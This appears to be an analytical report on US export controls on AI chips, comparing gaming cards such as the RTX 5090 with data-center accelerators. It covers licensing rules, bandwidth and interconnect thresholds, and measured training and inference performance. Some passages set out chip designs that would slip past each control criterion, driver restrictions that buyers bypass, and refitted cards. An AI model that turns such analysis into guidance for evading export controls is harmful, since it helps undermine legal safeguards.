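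Other evidence supports the stricter reading. When BIS summarized the new requirement, it mentioned an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States but none for consumer products. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. If ACA does not apply, a Brazilian shop would need a license for each RTX 5090 it sells to a gamer, including cards already in the country before the rule. An exporter should therefore assume that it needs a license for a local buyer until it confirms in the amended section 740.8 that ACA applies. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so card makers can still ask for an explicit consumer exclusion.

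The exclusion for American companies would help an American PC maker's office in São Paulo but not independent retailers. The exporter also has to file monthly reports, which began in December 2026, according to Gayed. PC Partner may be able to keep supplying its Indonesian factory, because BIS retained a separate exception for manufacturing. Selling the finished cards in Singapore is a different transaction and raises the same question about ACA.

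The November rule tightened the rules for China in one respect. BIS put its new control on remote access in part 744, and section 740.8 does not allow NAC for shipments that need a license under that part. If an exporter knows that its RTX 5090s are going to a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, it can't use the notification procedure and has to apply for a license. The film studio's 200 cards total about 1.3 million TPP, far below that limit.

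If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turns down a notification for a smaller buyer in China, the exporter can apply for a license. The RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704 is well under the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. But that policy applies to exports from the United States, and most gaming cards are made in Asia. To qualify, a board maker would have to send its cards through the United States and meet the policy's testing requirement and shipment limit. For an ordinary consumer product, selling the RTX 5090D is much simpler.

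## Drawing the line by memory and interconnect

TPP and performance density measure only arithmetic, but an AI chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. BIS has tried to control these abilities too, using interconnect speed as a criterion from 2022 to 2023 and memory bandwidth starting in 2025. Top accelerators are far ahead of gaming cards in both, so these measures might seem to separate the two kinds of chip better than arithmetic does.

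### Why fast arithmetic is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If it serves a single user, this sets an upper bound on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, which just fits into the RTX 5090's 32 GB. If the card has to read every weight to produce each token, its memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second limits it to 64 tokens per second. Nvidia's H200 accelerator reads 4,800 GB per second and could reach 171.

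Arithmetic speed hardly matters in this case. Each token takes about 28 billion operations, and the RTX 5090 could do enough arithmetic for some 15,000 tokens per second, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. The H20, the accelerator that Nvidia slowed down for China, has about a third of the RTX 5090's TPP, but it reads 4,000 GB per second and could produce up to 143 tokens per second, more than twice as many as the gaming card. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once or trains on many examples together, because it can read the weights once for all of them.

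Interconnect starts to matter when a model doesn't fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 70 GB, which one H200 can hold. A buyer with RTX 5090s would have to split it across several cards. If four cards each held a quarter of every layer, they could read the weights in parallel and reach 102 tokens per second, against 69 for the H200. But they would have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token in an 80-layer model. If each exchange took 30 microseconds, the four cards would be no faster than the single H200.

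In training, the amount of data is the bigger problem. Chips that work on different examples have to average their corrections to the weights after every step. For the 14-billion-weight model, the usual method requires each chip to send and receive close to 56 GB. An RTX 5090 has only PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so the exchange would take about 0.9 seconds. The H200 has NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between chips, and would need 0.12 seconds.

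A game normally runs on one card, which receives instructions and textures from the PC and sends finished pictures to the screen. Nvidia used to sell bridges that joined two gaming cards, but few games made good use of them, and Nvidia left the connector off the RTX 4090 in 2022. Games also need memory bandwidth, though less than AI does. Neighboring pixels often use the same textures, so the card can keep much of what it needs in a fast cache on the chip. The RTX 5090's cache holds 96 megabytes, so it helps little when the chip has to read all 28 GB of a model's weights for every token.

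Here are the relevant figures for some Nvidia products, with interconnect speeds counted in both directions:

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Main link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 24 GB GDDR | 1,008 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 32 GB GDDR | 1,792 | 128 |
| L40S | Servers | 5,864 | 48 GB GDDR | 864 | 64 |
| A100 (smaller version) | Servers | 4,992 | 40 GB HBM | 1,555 | 600 |
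| H20 | Servers in China | 2,368 | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | Servers | 15,832 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 | 900 |

### The interconnect condition of 2022

The first chip rule used the gap in the last column. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that BIS was restricting only chips that met both a speed and an interconnect threshold. A chip had to exceed 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which corresponds to a TPP of 4,800, and exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second.

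*Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), an overview by the law firm Arent Fox, gives the second condition more precisely. BIS added up the transfer rates in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to "volatile memories", the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

Gaming cards escaped the rule because it did not count memory connections, so BIS had no need to mention games or consumers. The RTX 4090 went on sale on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS released the rule. It performs 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which met the first condition. Its memory connection carries 1,008 GB per second and would have met the second condition if BIS had counted it. The card's PCI Express connection, which did count, carries only 64 GB per second, about a tenth of the limit.

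The A100 was just over the limit. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. The H800, an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 GB per second, followed in March 2023. Both chips kept their fast memory and the arithmetic speed that matters for AI.

The slower links were a fairly small handicap. In the training example above, an H800 would need 0.28 seconds for each exchange instead of 0.12, but a chip can do much of its arithmetic while the data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 compute blocks, about 15 percent, to manage the traffic between chips so the rest could keep computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already dropped the condition in October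 2023 because such chips were almost as good for training as the restricted ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have lowered the interconnect limit instead of dropping it. A limit of 200 GB per second would have covered the A800 and H800 but not the RTX 4090. It would also have left out the L40S and the L4, server cards that have only PCI Express. BIS chose to cover those cards as well, and dropping the interconnect condition brought the RTX 4090 under the rule too. BIS announced the removal of the condition and the new consumer exemption together in its October 2023 press release. Consumer cards now needed an explicit exemption because the interconnect condition, which had kept them outside the rule for a year without drawing notice, was gone.

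### How memory bandwidth became a criterion in 2025

The October 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 while cutting the chip's arithmetic speed to stay under the limits. The H20 was legal to export under those rules and well suited to running trained models.

On April 15, 2025, Nvidia said in a filing that the government had told it six days earlier about a new license requirement for exports to China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia said the government was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 accelerator the next day.

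Neither company gave a numerical limit in its filing or mentioned gaming cards. Taken literally, Nvidia's wording would not cover any of its gaming cards, since even the fastest has less than half of the H20's memory bandwidth. The numbers come from the press. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers they would need licenses for chips that reached any of these levels:

- 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth
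- 1,100 GB per second of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB per second for the two combined

The investment bank Jefferies, by contrast, estimated the memory bandwidth cap at 1,700 to 1,800 GB per second. BIS has not published a figure. It imposed the requirement through letters to individual companies, as it had done for the A100 and H100 in 2022, shortly before the first rule. When computer makers asked in October 2022 what such letters meant for companies that had not received one, Kendler declined to say whether specific letters existed.

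#### The RTX 5090D and its replacement

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D for China in January 2025. It advertised the card at 2,375 TOPS, measured at 4-bit precision with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,187.5 TOPS, and multiplying it by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750, about 1 percent under the consumer limit. Unlike the RTX 4090D, the card kept all the compute blocks of the full version, the RTX 5090. Nvidia limited only its AI arithmetic, so games ran about as fast on both cards.

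In spring 2025 Chinese and technology news outlets reported that Nvidia had stopped supplying the card. They linked this to the April letter, because the card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second was above the reported limits. In August Nvidia brought out the RTX 5090D V2:

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active compute blocks | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
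| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |

Nvidia made the change by leaving out 4 of the 16 memory chips. Each chip has its own connection to the processor, so the card lost a quarter of its bandwidth along with a quarter of its capacity.

The V2's specifications are the best public evidence for the lower of the reported limits. If Nvidia had left out only two memory chips, the card would have had 28 GB and 1,568 GB per second. That would have satisfied the Jefferies estimate and the combined limit of 1,700, since PCI Express adds only 128, but not a limit of 1,400. The RTX PRO 6000D, the professional card for China, reportedly has a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second, which also fits a limit of 1,400. Still, Nvidia has not said publicly that the letter ended the RTX 5090D, so the explanation remains an inference, though a strong one.

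Reviewers noticed little difference between the two versions in games, but the cut matters more for AI. The 14-billion-weight model no longer fits on the card at 16 bits, and models that do fit generate up to 25 percent fewer tokens per second for a single user. The cut worked reasonably well as a way to reduce AI performance without hurting gamers, although China has since banned imports of the card.

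The April 2025 letter may also affect the full RTX 5090. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave itself the power to require licenses from individual companies when it sees a risk of diversion to a Chinese supercomputer, and it ruled out license exceptions in those cases. If the letter was issued under that power and the same terms still apply, Nvidia could not use the notification procedure for an RTX 5090, though a board maker that had received no such letter still could.

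### Could an RTX 5090 get a license on the H200's terms?

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a memory-bandwidth limit to its published policy. It reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the usual kind of working memory, and BIS explicitly counts both GDDR and HBM. Unlike the limit in the April letter, which determined whether Nvidia needed a license, the January limit determines how BIS treats an application.

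The RTX 5090 is far below both ceilings, at 32 percent of the TPP limit and 28 percent of the bandwidth limit. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each. BIS did not restrict the policy to data-center products, so an exporter could in principle get a license for RTX 5090s on the terms that BIS wrote for the H200. But BIS evidently had large accelerators in mind when it wrote the conditions, and several are awkward for a gaming card:

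- **Route.** If a board maker applies to ship the card to China directly from a factory in Taiwan or Vietnam, BIS still presumes that it will refuse.
- **Supply.** The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American users. Nvidia may be able to show this, but a company that only builds cards around Nvidia's chips knows little about how TSMC divides up its production.
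- **Quantity.** The total TPP shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. The RTX 5090 sells well in the United States, so this leaves plenty of room. However, BIS also asks for the number of units shipped to "commercial customers", and it is unclear whether people who buy a card to play games count.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory has to check a sample from every shipment. The cost weighs more heavily on a card that launched at $1,999 than on an accelerator that costs many times as much.
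- **The buyer.** The exporter has to describe the physical security at the place where the chips will go, how the recipient screens remote users, and who those users are if they come from China or seven other listed places. A data center can supply this, but a shop can't vouch for the homes of a thousand customers.

In its summary, BIS also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The RTX 5090 had been on sale there for almost a year, but a later generation of gaming cards would not qualify. BIS left this condition out of the text of the regulation, so it is unclear how strictly BIS would apply it.

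BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 additional applications a year, which suggests a few large deals rather than retail trade. The most likely applicant for RTX 5090s would be an exporter selling to a company with a data center. But a company that can meet all these conditions can also ask for H200s, which have more than twice the TPP and over four times the memory, so it would choose the gaming card mainly for its price.

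### Transistors and HBM at the foundry

Because foundries can't reliably check how fast a customer's chip will be, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told them in October 2023 to be suspicious if a product combined more than 50 billion transistors with HBM. This warning sign missed chips such as the L4, which falls under paragraph .a but has about 36 billion transistors and uses GDDR memory. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the thresholds. It also described how a customer could order dies just under the limit and have a packaging company combine them into a more powerful product.

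BIS responded with its presumption that advanced logic chips are .a chips for data centers. It covers every logic chip from the 16- and 14-nanometer generation onward, and any with non-planar transistors, however small. In the January 2025 version there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized". At first, authorized designers included most companies headquartered in Taiwan and friendly countries, provided that the foundry reported on them. Since April 13, 2026, a company also has to have applied for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application.
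- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed places, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

The limit stays at 30 billion transistors for chips with HBM, but for chips without it the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This gives ordinary processors and graphics chips some room to add transistors.

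BIS estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. Claiming that part of the silicon is empty therefore doesn't lower a customer's count. If a process fits 140 million transistors per square millimeter, the limit of 30 billion corresponds to about 214 square millimeters of silicon. At that density, the RTX 5070's 263-square-millimeter die would count as about 37 billion transistors, although it actually has 31 billion, and would exceed even the 2027 limit. Nvidia doesn't need this route because BIS has approved it as a designer, but a new company with a similar gaming chip might.

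#### What changed in November 2026

In November 2026 BIS closed the two transistor-count routes to many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the routes are no longer available if the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers now need approval or authorization. According to 이, BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that split AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. Small designers without approval had been the main users of these routes.

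BIS described the change as a way to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. It also affects chips well outside AI. A Singapore start-up designing a 5-billion-transistor camera chip could previously rely on its packaging company's transistor count. Now the foundry has to treat the chip as a data-center accelerator until BIS approves the designer, because the presumption has no lower size limit. Singapore is not in the country groups whose companies can become authorized designers, so approval is the start-up's only option. The controls now depend more on who designed the chip, and less on technical tests, than they did in 2025.

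### Designs that would defeat each measure

#### HBM

HBM is the easiest of these features to check, since anyone who opens the package can see the stacks. In December 2024, BIS also defined HBM by its performance, as memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter of its area. By rough calculation, the GDDR chips on an RTX 5090 deliver about 0.7 and the stacks in an H200 about 7, so HBM sold under another name would be easy to identify.

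HBM is good evidence that a new chip is for data centers, because it is too expensive for current gaming cards, though AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, had 16 GB of it and sold for $699. The absence of HBM is much weaker evidence that a chip is for gaming. The L40S is a data-center chip that uses GDDR, and in September 2025 Nvidia announced another, the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR for the part of AI work that needs more arithmetic than bandwidth. If BIS exempted every chip without HBM, designers could avoid the controls by building powerful accelerators around GDDR.

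Some accelerators use almost no external memory. The American company Groq put 230 megabytes of very fast SRAM on its first AI chip and spread each model over hundreds of chips. The chip has no HBM and no DRAM bandwidth, so a limit on either would not restrict it. Its TPP of about 6,000 would still exceed the arithmetic threshold.

#### Memory bandwidth

A limit on memory bandwidth would restrict something AI users care about directly, but gaming cards and accelerators already overlap in bandwidth. The RTX 5090 reads its memory faster than the 40 GB A100 and twice as fast as the L40S. Any limit low enough to cover both of those server cards would also cover the gaming card.

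Users can also reduce the bandwidth they need by shrinking the model. Storing the 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces it to 7 GB and raises the upper bound on an RTX 5090D V2 to 192 tokens per second. That is three times the upper bound for the full RTX 5090 at 16 bits, though the model loses some accuracy. The smaller model would also run faster on the H200, so the gap between the chips remains, but the restricted card becomes good enough for more purposes.

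#### Interconnect

The widest gap between gaming cards and top accelerators is in interconnect speed. The H200's NVLink is seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's PCI Express connection, while the H200's memory bandwidth is less than three times the RTX 5090's. Gamers would lose nothing from a limit on interconnect speed, since games run on one card.

The A800 and H800 showed that a designer can stay just below such a limit. Under the 2022 wording, BIS did not count connections to memory, so a designer could also have avoided the limit by letting two processors exchange data through shared memory. BIS closed this gap in its January 2026 definitions, which count every connection to DRAM toward either interconnect or memory bandwidth. Connections between chips in the same package don't count as interconnect, but BIS counts the processing performance of the whole package.

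A fixed limit on interconnect speed would also need updating, because PCI Express doubles in speed with each generation. The seventh, released in 2025, allows 512 GB per second in both directions combined, and the eighth is due to pass 600 GB per second. An ordinary gaming card with that connection would meet the interconnect condition in the 2022 rule, which did not cover the RTX 4090 because its interconnect was too slow.

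The hardest pair to separate is the RTX 4090 and the L40S, which share a die. Both use GDDR and have the same PCI Express connection, and the gaming card has the higher memory bandwidth, so no limit on HBM, bandwidth or interconnect could restrict the L40S without also restricting the RTX 4090. A TPP limit between their scores of 5,285 and 5,864 would separate them, but it would also restrict the RTX 5090. A limit on memory capacity would work in principle, since the L40S has 48 GB and the RTX 4090 has 24 GB. However, BIS sets no such limit, and Chinese workshops already fit gaming cards with extra memory.

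## How well consumer cards do data-center AI work

On paper, one H200 accelerator does as much arithmetic as 1.2 to 4.7 RTX 5090 gaming cards, depending on numerical precision. Its lead is larger in memory and in links to other chips, but how much those matter depends on the job. A small trained model fits on one gaming card and needs no links, while training the largest models takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

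The table below compares the RTX 5090 with the H200, which BIS may license for China case by case, and the B300 from 2025, which is far above the ceiling for such licenses. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model on RTX 5090s, gives the speeds for the RTX 5090 and H200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the B300's figures. All speeds are for dense matrices, and the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds assume that the chip sums products at 32 bits.

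| | RTX 5090 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 209.5 | 989.5 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 419 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 1,676 | Not supported | 14,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR | 141 GB HBM | 270 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Main link to other chips (GB/s, both directions) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
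| Error correction | Inside the memory chips | Memory, caches and registers | Memory, caches and registers |
| Power limit | 575 W | 700 W | 1,100 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch, about $6,000 in November 2026 | More than $25,000 | About 1.4 times the H200's |
| 16-bit gigaflops per dollar | 105 at launch, 35 in November 2026 | Up to 40 | Up to 65 |

The prices are approximate because Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its accelerators. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) puts the H100 at $25,000 or more, and the H200 has the same arithmetic speed and costs at least as much. The B300's price is derived from a performance-per-dollar comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who had to estimate the price. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that even the cheapest air-cooled versions of the gaming card, the RTX 5090, cost at least three times the list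 price (*Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*).

### What stands in the way of large groups

#### Memory

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, its latest correction and the running averages that guide the next one. An RTX 5090 can hold this data for 2 billion weights, an H200 for almost 9 billion and a B300 for about 17 billion. The model that Luo and colleagues trained has about 2 billion weights, so it would have filled a card and left no room for the training examples. They split it into two stages on different cards, and later into four.

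*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calls memory the most significant limit on training large models, but the manufacturer chooses how much to put on a card. Nvidia puts 96 GB on the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090. Memory bandwidth is closer to a physical limit because the die connects only to GDDR, and HBM would require a different chip.

#### Links between cards

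The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, and nobody can add it to a finished chip. The cards must use PCI Express instead, which slows them more when they exchange data more often. Luo and colleagues ruled out splitting individual layers across cards, because that requires exchanges within every layer. Instead, they gave each card a block of whole layers, or a different batch of text. On 24 cards, each card sustained 238 teraflops, about 73 percent of its theoretical peak for their mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On 96 cards, this fell 19 percent to 192 teraflops per card. They had kept the amount of text per training step the same, so each card had less to calculate between exchanges.

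#### Features that the driver blocks

Nvidia's driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to each other or to a network adapter, so the data has to pass through the server's main memory first. Gupta and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this restriction on the RTX 4090 was in the software, not the chip, and Luo and colleagues found the same for the RTX 5090. They bypassed the restriction and found that groups of cards exchanged data at roughly half the speed when it was in place.

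The halved speed would have had little effect on this model's training on 24 cards. By rough calculation, the blocks would have added at most half a second to each training step, which took about 13 seconds, so the delay would have been under 4 percent. On 96 cards a step took only 4 seconds, so the same delay would have mattered more. Nvidia could remove the blocks with a software update, and some buyers have already removed them without Nvidia's help.

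The blocks also affect what outsiders can infer from published software. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a model on data-center chips partly because its code enabled direct transfers over the network, a feature gaming cards officially lack. That inference is weaker now that a research group has made the feature work on RTX 5090s.

#### Halved arithmetic

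The RTX PRO 6000 shows that the half-speed limit on gaming cards' 32-bit additions is a product choice. At 4 bits, where Nvidia doesn't apply the limit, the professional card is 1.2 times as fast as the RTX 5090 because it has more active compute blocks and a higher clock speed. At 16 bits, where the limit applies, it is 2.4 times as fast, twice the 4-bit ratio.

This restriction is the most expensive obstacle to ordinary training because it doubles the number of cards a buyer needs. Nvidia could lift it, which would double the card's training speed without changing its TPP.

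Developers are also moving to number formats with fewer bits, which reduces consumer cards' disadvantage. In 4-bit arithmetic, one RTX 5090 reaches 85 percent of the H200's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is the H200's fastest format.

#### Heat, size and failures

The bulky coolers on most RTX 5090s are easy to avoid. Nvidia's own version takes up two slots, according to the company's *GeForce RTX 5090*. Luo and colleagues ran eight cards in each server.

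Electricity costs are harder to reduce. Matching one H200 in 16-bit arithmetic takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H200. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs about $2,100 a year. Even if Nvidia removed the limit on 32-bit additions, the gaming cards would need about twice as much power as the H200.

Large groups of chips also fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. It attributed 72 of them to faulty memory, even though those chips had full error correction. The GDDR7 memory on an RTX 5090 corrects small errors internally, but data-center accelerators also check the data in their caches and registers. An undetected error can do more damage than a crash because it may spoil days of training before anyone notices.

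### Refitted cards

Workshops in China remove some of these obstacles. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops that salvage processors from dead boards and use them to build cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions. The best-known product is an RTX 4090 with 48 GB of memory instead of 24 and a cooler slim enough for a server.

A refitted RTX 4090 is close to an L40S, the server card with the same die. It has the same amount of memory, about 10 percent fewer active compute blocks and slightly more memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight. That would require two ordinary RTX 4090s but fits on one refitted card, which could generate up to 29 tokens per second for a single user.

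The extra memory does not make the card calculate or communicate faster. It still reaches only 165 teraflops in 16-bit training arithmetic, compared with 362 for the L40S. Refitting therefore helps most with running and adapting mid-sized models. The buyer also depends on the quality of a workshop's soldering and has no claim against Nvidia if the card fails.

### Running small models

Consumer cards do data-center AI work well. Knoop and Holtmann rented RTX 5090s and two cheaper gaming cards, the RTX 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti, and ran four openly available models with 8 to 27 billion weights. They tested 79 combinations of card, model, number format and type of request. The requests included short chats and questions about long documents.

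A single RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision generated up to 6,894 tokens per second across many short chats. With 64 users at once, it generated 4,678 tokens per second, or 73 for each user, which is several times faster than people read. It was slower with long documents, generating 411 tokens per second in total when eight users each submitted about 8,000 tokens of text. In that test, it took 0.45 seconds to begin an answer, compared with almost 10 seconds for the RTX 5060 Ti.

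Shrinking a model to 4 bits per weight reduced its accuracy only slightly. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-weight model ran 58 percent faster than at 16 bits, used 41 percent less energy per token and scored about two percentage points lower on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A 12-billion-weight model scored about four points lower on both.

Adding a second card raised speed on the long documents by 14 to 57 percent, depending on the card and the model, which is much less than its price would suggest. In a test that switched between several specialized versions of one model, two RTX 5090s were slower than one because exchanging data took more time than sharing the work saved. A company with many users would do better to put a complete copy of the model on each card.

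Knoop and Holtmann calculated that a $2,000 RTX 5090 processing 30 million tokens a day would pay for itself in 292 days, compared with running the same workload on OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. By September 2026 a standard card cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). At that price, it would take about two years to pay for itself. The experiment shows that gaming cards are good enough for small models, but it included no data-center accelerators, so it doesn't show how many gaming cards an H200 would replace.

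### Running large models

The largest model in those tests had 27 billion weights, and at 16 bits it did not fit on any of the setups. Leading open models are far bigger. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 671 GB, which would require 21 RTX 5090s, or three servers with eight cards each. One server with eight H200s would hold the model with 457 GB to spare, compared with 97 GB on the 24 gaming cards. The chips also need memory to store the text of every conversation in progress, so the gaming cards could serve fewer users at a time.

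The gaming cards could divide the model into blocks of layers and pass each token from card to card. This requires little data traffic, but the cards work one after another, so a single user gets the speed of one card. Reading 37 GB per token at 1,792 GB per second limits that to 48 tokens per second. Eight H200s can work on each layer together, which raises the theoretical limit above 1,000 tokens per second, although exchanging data between the chips keeps real speeds far lower.

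Forty-eight tokens per second would be fast enough for a chatbot. That speed is a bigger problem for AI agents, which may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, and for training methods in which a model must generate many long answers to learn from.

A user who accepts slow output can run a large model on much less hardware. In February 2025, KTransformers, an open-source project with developers at Tsinghua University, reported running a 4-bit version of DeepSeek's R1, which is the same size as V3, with a single RTX 4090D. Most of the weights stayed in the server's ordinary memory and were handled by its processors. The system generated about 14 tokens per second and served one user at a time, so it suits a researcher studying the model more than a company selling access to it.

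Gaming cards can therefore run large models, but inefficiently. The 24 RTX 5090s would draw up to 13.8 kilowatts, two and a half times as much as the eight H200s.

### Fine-tuning and training small models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, to teach it a task or change its behavior. Adjusting every weight takes as much memory per weight as the original training did. Another method uses less memory by freezing the model and training only a small set of additional weights. The 2023 paper "QLoRA" used a version of this method to fine-tune a 33-billion-weight model in less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. Anyone who owns a fast gaming card can therefore do most fine-tuning.

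Training a model from scratch takes much longer, and Luo and colleagues provide the best measurements on current gaming cards. They trained their model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, starting with 24 RTX 5090s and finishing with 96. This used 22,514 card-hours, which they valued at $6,900. The model's average score on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge beat that of Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and came close to that of its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers then fine-tuned versions of their model on the same kind of hardware.

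The training methods, as well as the cards, kept the cost low. Training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic made the run 1.36 times as fast with almost no loss of quality. A better ordering of the training text, combined with averaging several late versions of the model, cut the cost of reaching a given score by more than half. A buyer with H200s could use the same methods. The $6,900 excludes failed runs, preparatory experiments and salaries.

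The servers in this experiment had a fast data-center network, so the experiment doesn't show what gaming cards can do over ordinary connections. The closest evidence comes from a late-2024 run on accelerators, in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-weight model on H100 servers on three continents. Each server held a complete copy of the model and exchanged corrections with the others only once every 100 steps, and the chips still spent most of their time calculating. A server with eight RTX 5090s has enough memory to train a model of up to 16 billion weights this way. The method reduces traffic between servers but doesn't help with models too big for one server.

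### Frontier training

The training run by Luo and colleagues took about 1.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, some 1,200 times as many, and the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶. If RTX 5090s each sustained the 192 teraflops they reached in the group of 96, a GPT-4-sized run would need 12,000 of them for 100 days, and one of the largest 2025 runs would need 300,000 for the same time.

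They would probably not keep up that speed. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with a trillion weights takes 16,000 GB of memory. A single copy would fill 500 RTX 5090s in 63 servers, which would have to exchange data over a network throughout every step. Nvidia sells a rack that can hold the whole copy, with 72 accelerators of the B300's generation connected by NVLink.

Using more cards would also mean more interruptions from failures. If RTX 5090s failed as often as Meta's H100s, a group of 300,000 would be interrupted about every ten minutes, and a group of 12,000 five or six times a day. Engineers can design the software so that a failure stops only part of the group, but the spare cards and repeated work raise the cost further.

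These are calculations, and none of the experiments described here used more than 96 gaming cards. IAPS ran its own simulations and similarly judged that a determined Chinese effort to stockpile consumer cards could quickly replicate GPT-4 but would not keep up with the leading models.

### How the gap has changed

Before the RTX 5090 came out, IAPS estimated that data-center accelerators would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It based the consumer cards' performance penalty on published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing, and its forecasts on simulations of Chinese stockpiling through 2035. It assumed that buyers would put substantial engineering work into their clusters, in which case it expected consumer cards to fall behind mainly because of their lower arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

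The 73 percent that Luo and colleagues reached supports that assumption for small models. Their cards sustained 192 to 238 teraflops, about half the roughly 400 per H100 that Meta reported for Llama 3. This comparison understates the H100's advantage, because Meta was training a model 200 times as large on thousands of chips and used 16-bit arithmetic, while Luo and colleagues mostly used 8-bit. A factor of three for large models looks reasonable for H100-class chips.

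Newer accelerators have moved further ahead. The table shows how many times better each accelerator is than the gaming card:

| | H100 and RTX 4090 (2022) | H200 and RTX 5090 | B300 and RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit additions | 6.0 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Memory size | 3.3 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

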